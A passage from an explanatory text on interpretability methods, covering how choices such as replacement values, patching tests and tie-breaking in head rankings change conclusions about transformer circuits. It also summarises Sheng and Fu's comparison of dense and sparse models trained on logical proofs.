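In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made the same six choices. Apparently minor changes to these choices often led to very different scores for published circuits.

Changing only the replacement value can reverse the conclusion about whether a feature matters, as in the background section's example of a feature with the same activation on every prompt. In the addition experiment, a feature that recognises addition would keep its value if the replacement came from 41 + 27, because that is also an addition problem, so the answer would seem not to depend on the feature. Setting the feature to zero instead might stop the model from adding at all.

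Restoring A, B and C to their clean-run values in a corrupted run does not test the arrow from B to C, even if this recovers the right answer, because C's restored value already includes everything that contributed to it in the clean run. The circuit benchmark uses a stricter test. It corrupts every edge outside the proposed circuit, so that clean information can reach the output only along the listed edges.

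In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found similar problems with comparisons between circuits. They trained dense transformers and sparse ones, which had most of their weights fixed at zero, to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They then asked whether a dense model and a sparse one used the same circuit.

The overlap in connections between components was low and sometimes close to chance, while the overlap in the ten highest-ranked attention heads was much higher. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap in heads fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. For example, if 40 heads tie for ten places in each model, a rule that always takes the lowest-numbered heads selects the same ten both times, while random choices would share only 2.5 heads on average. This difference arises even when the scores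 don't change, unlike the variation in EAP circuits between samples of prompts.

Sheng and Fu also used an intervention to test whether certain components help a model combine logical rules. Some of their proofs needed one rule, such as combining p and q into "p and q", while others needed two, such as using that result to prove "(p and q) or r". The circuits for the two-rule proofs contained components that were absent from the circuits for the individual rules. In a sparse model trained with reinforcement learning, ablating these extra components reduced accuracy on the two-rule proofs but largely preserved it on the single-rule ones. This is better evidence of the components' role than their position in a diagram, because it shows which behaviour the model loses without them.
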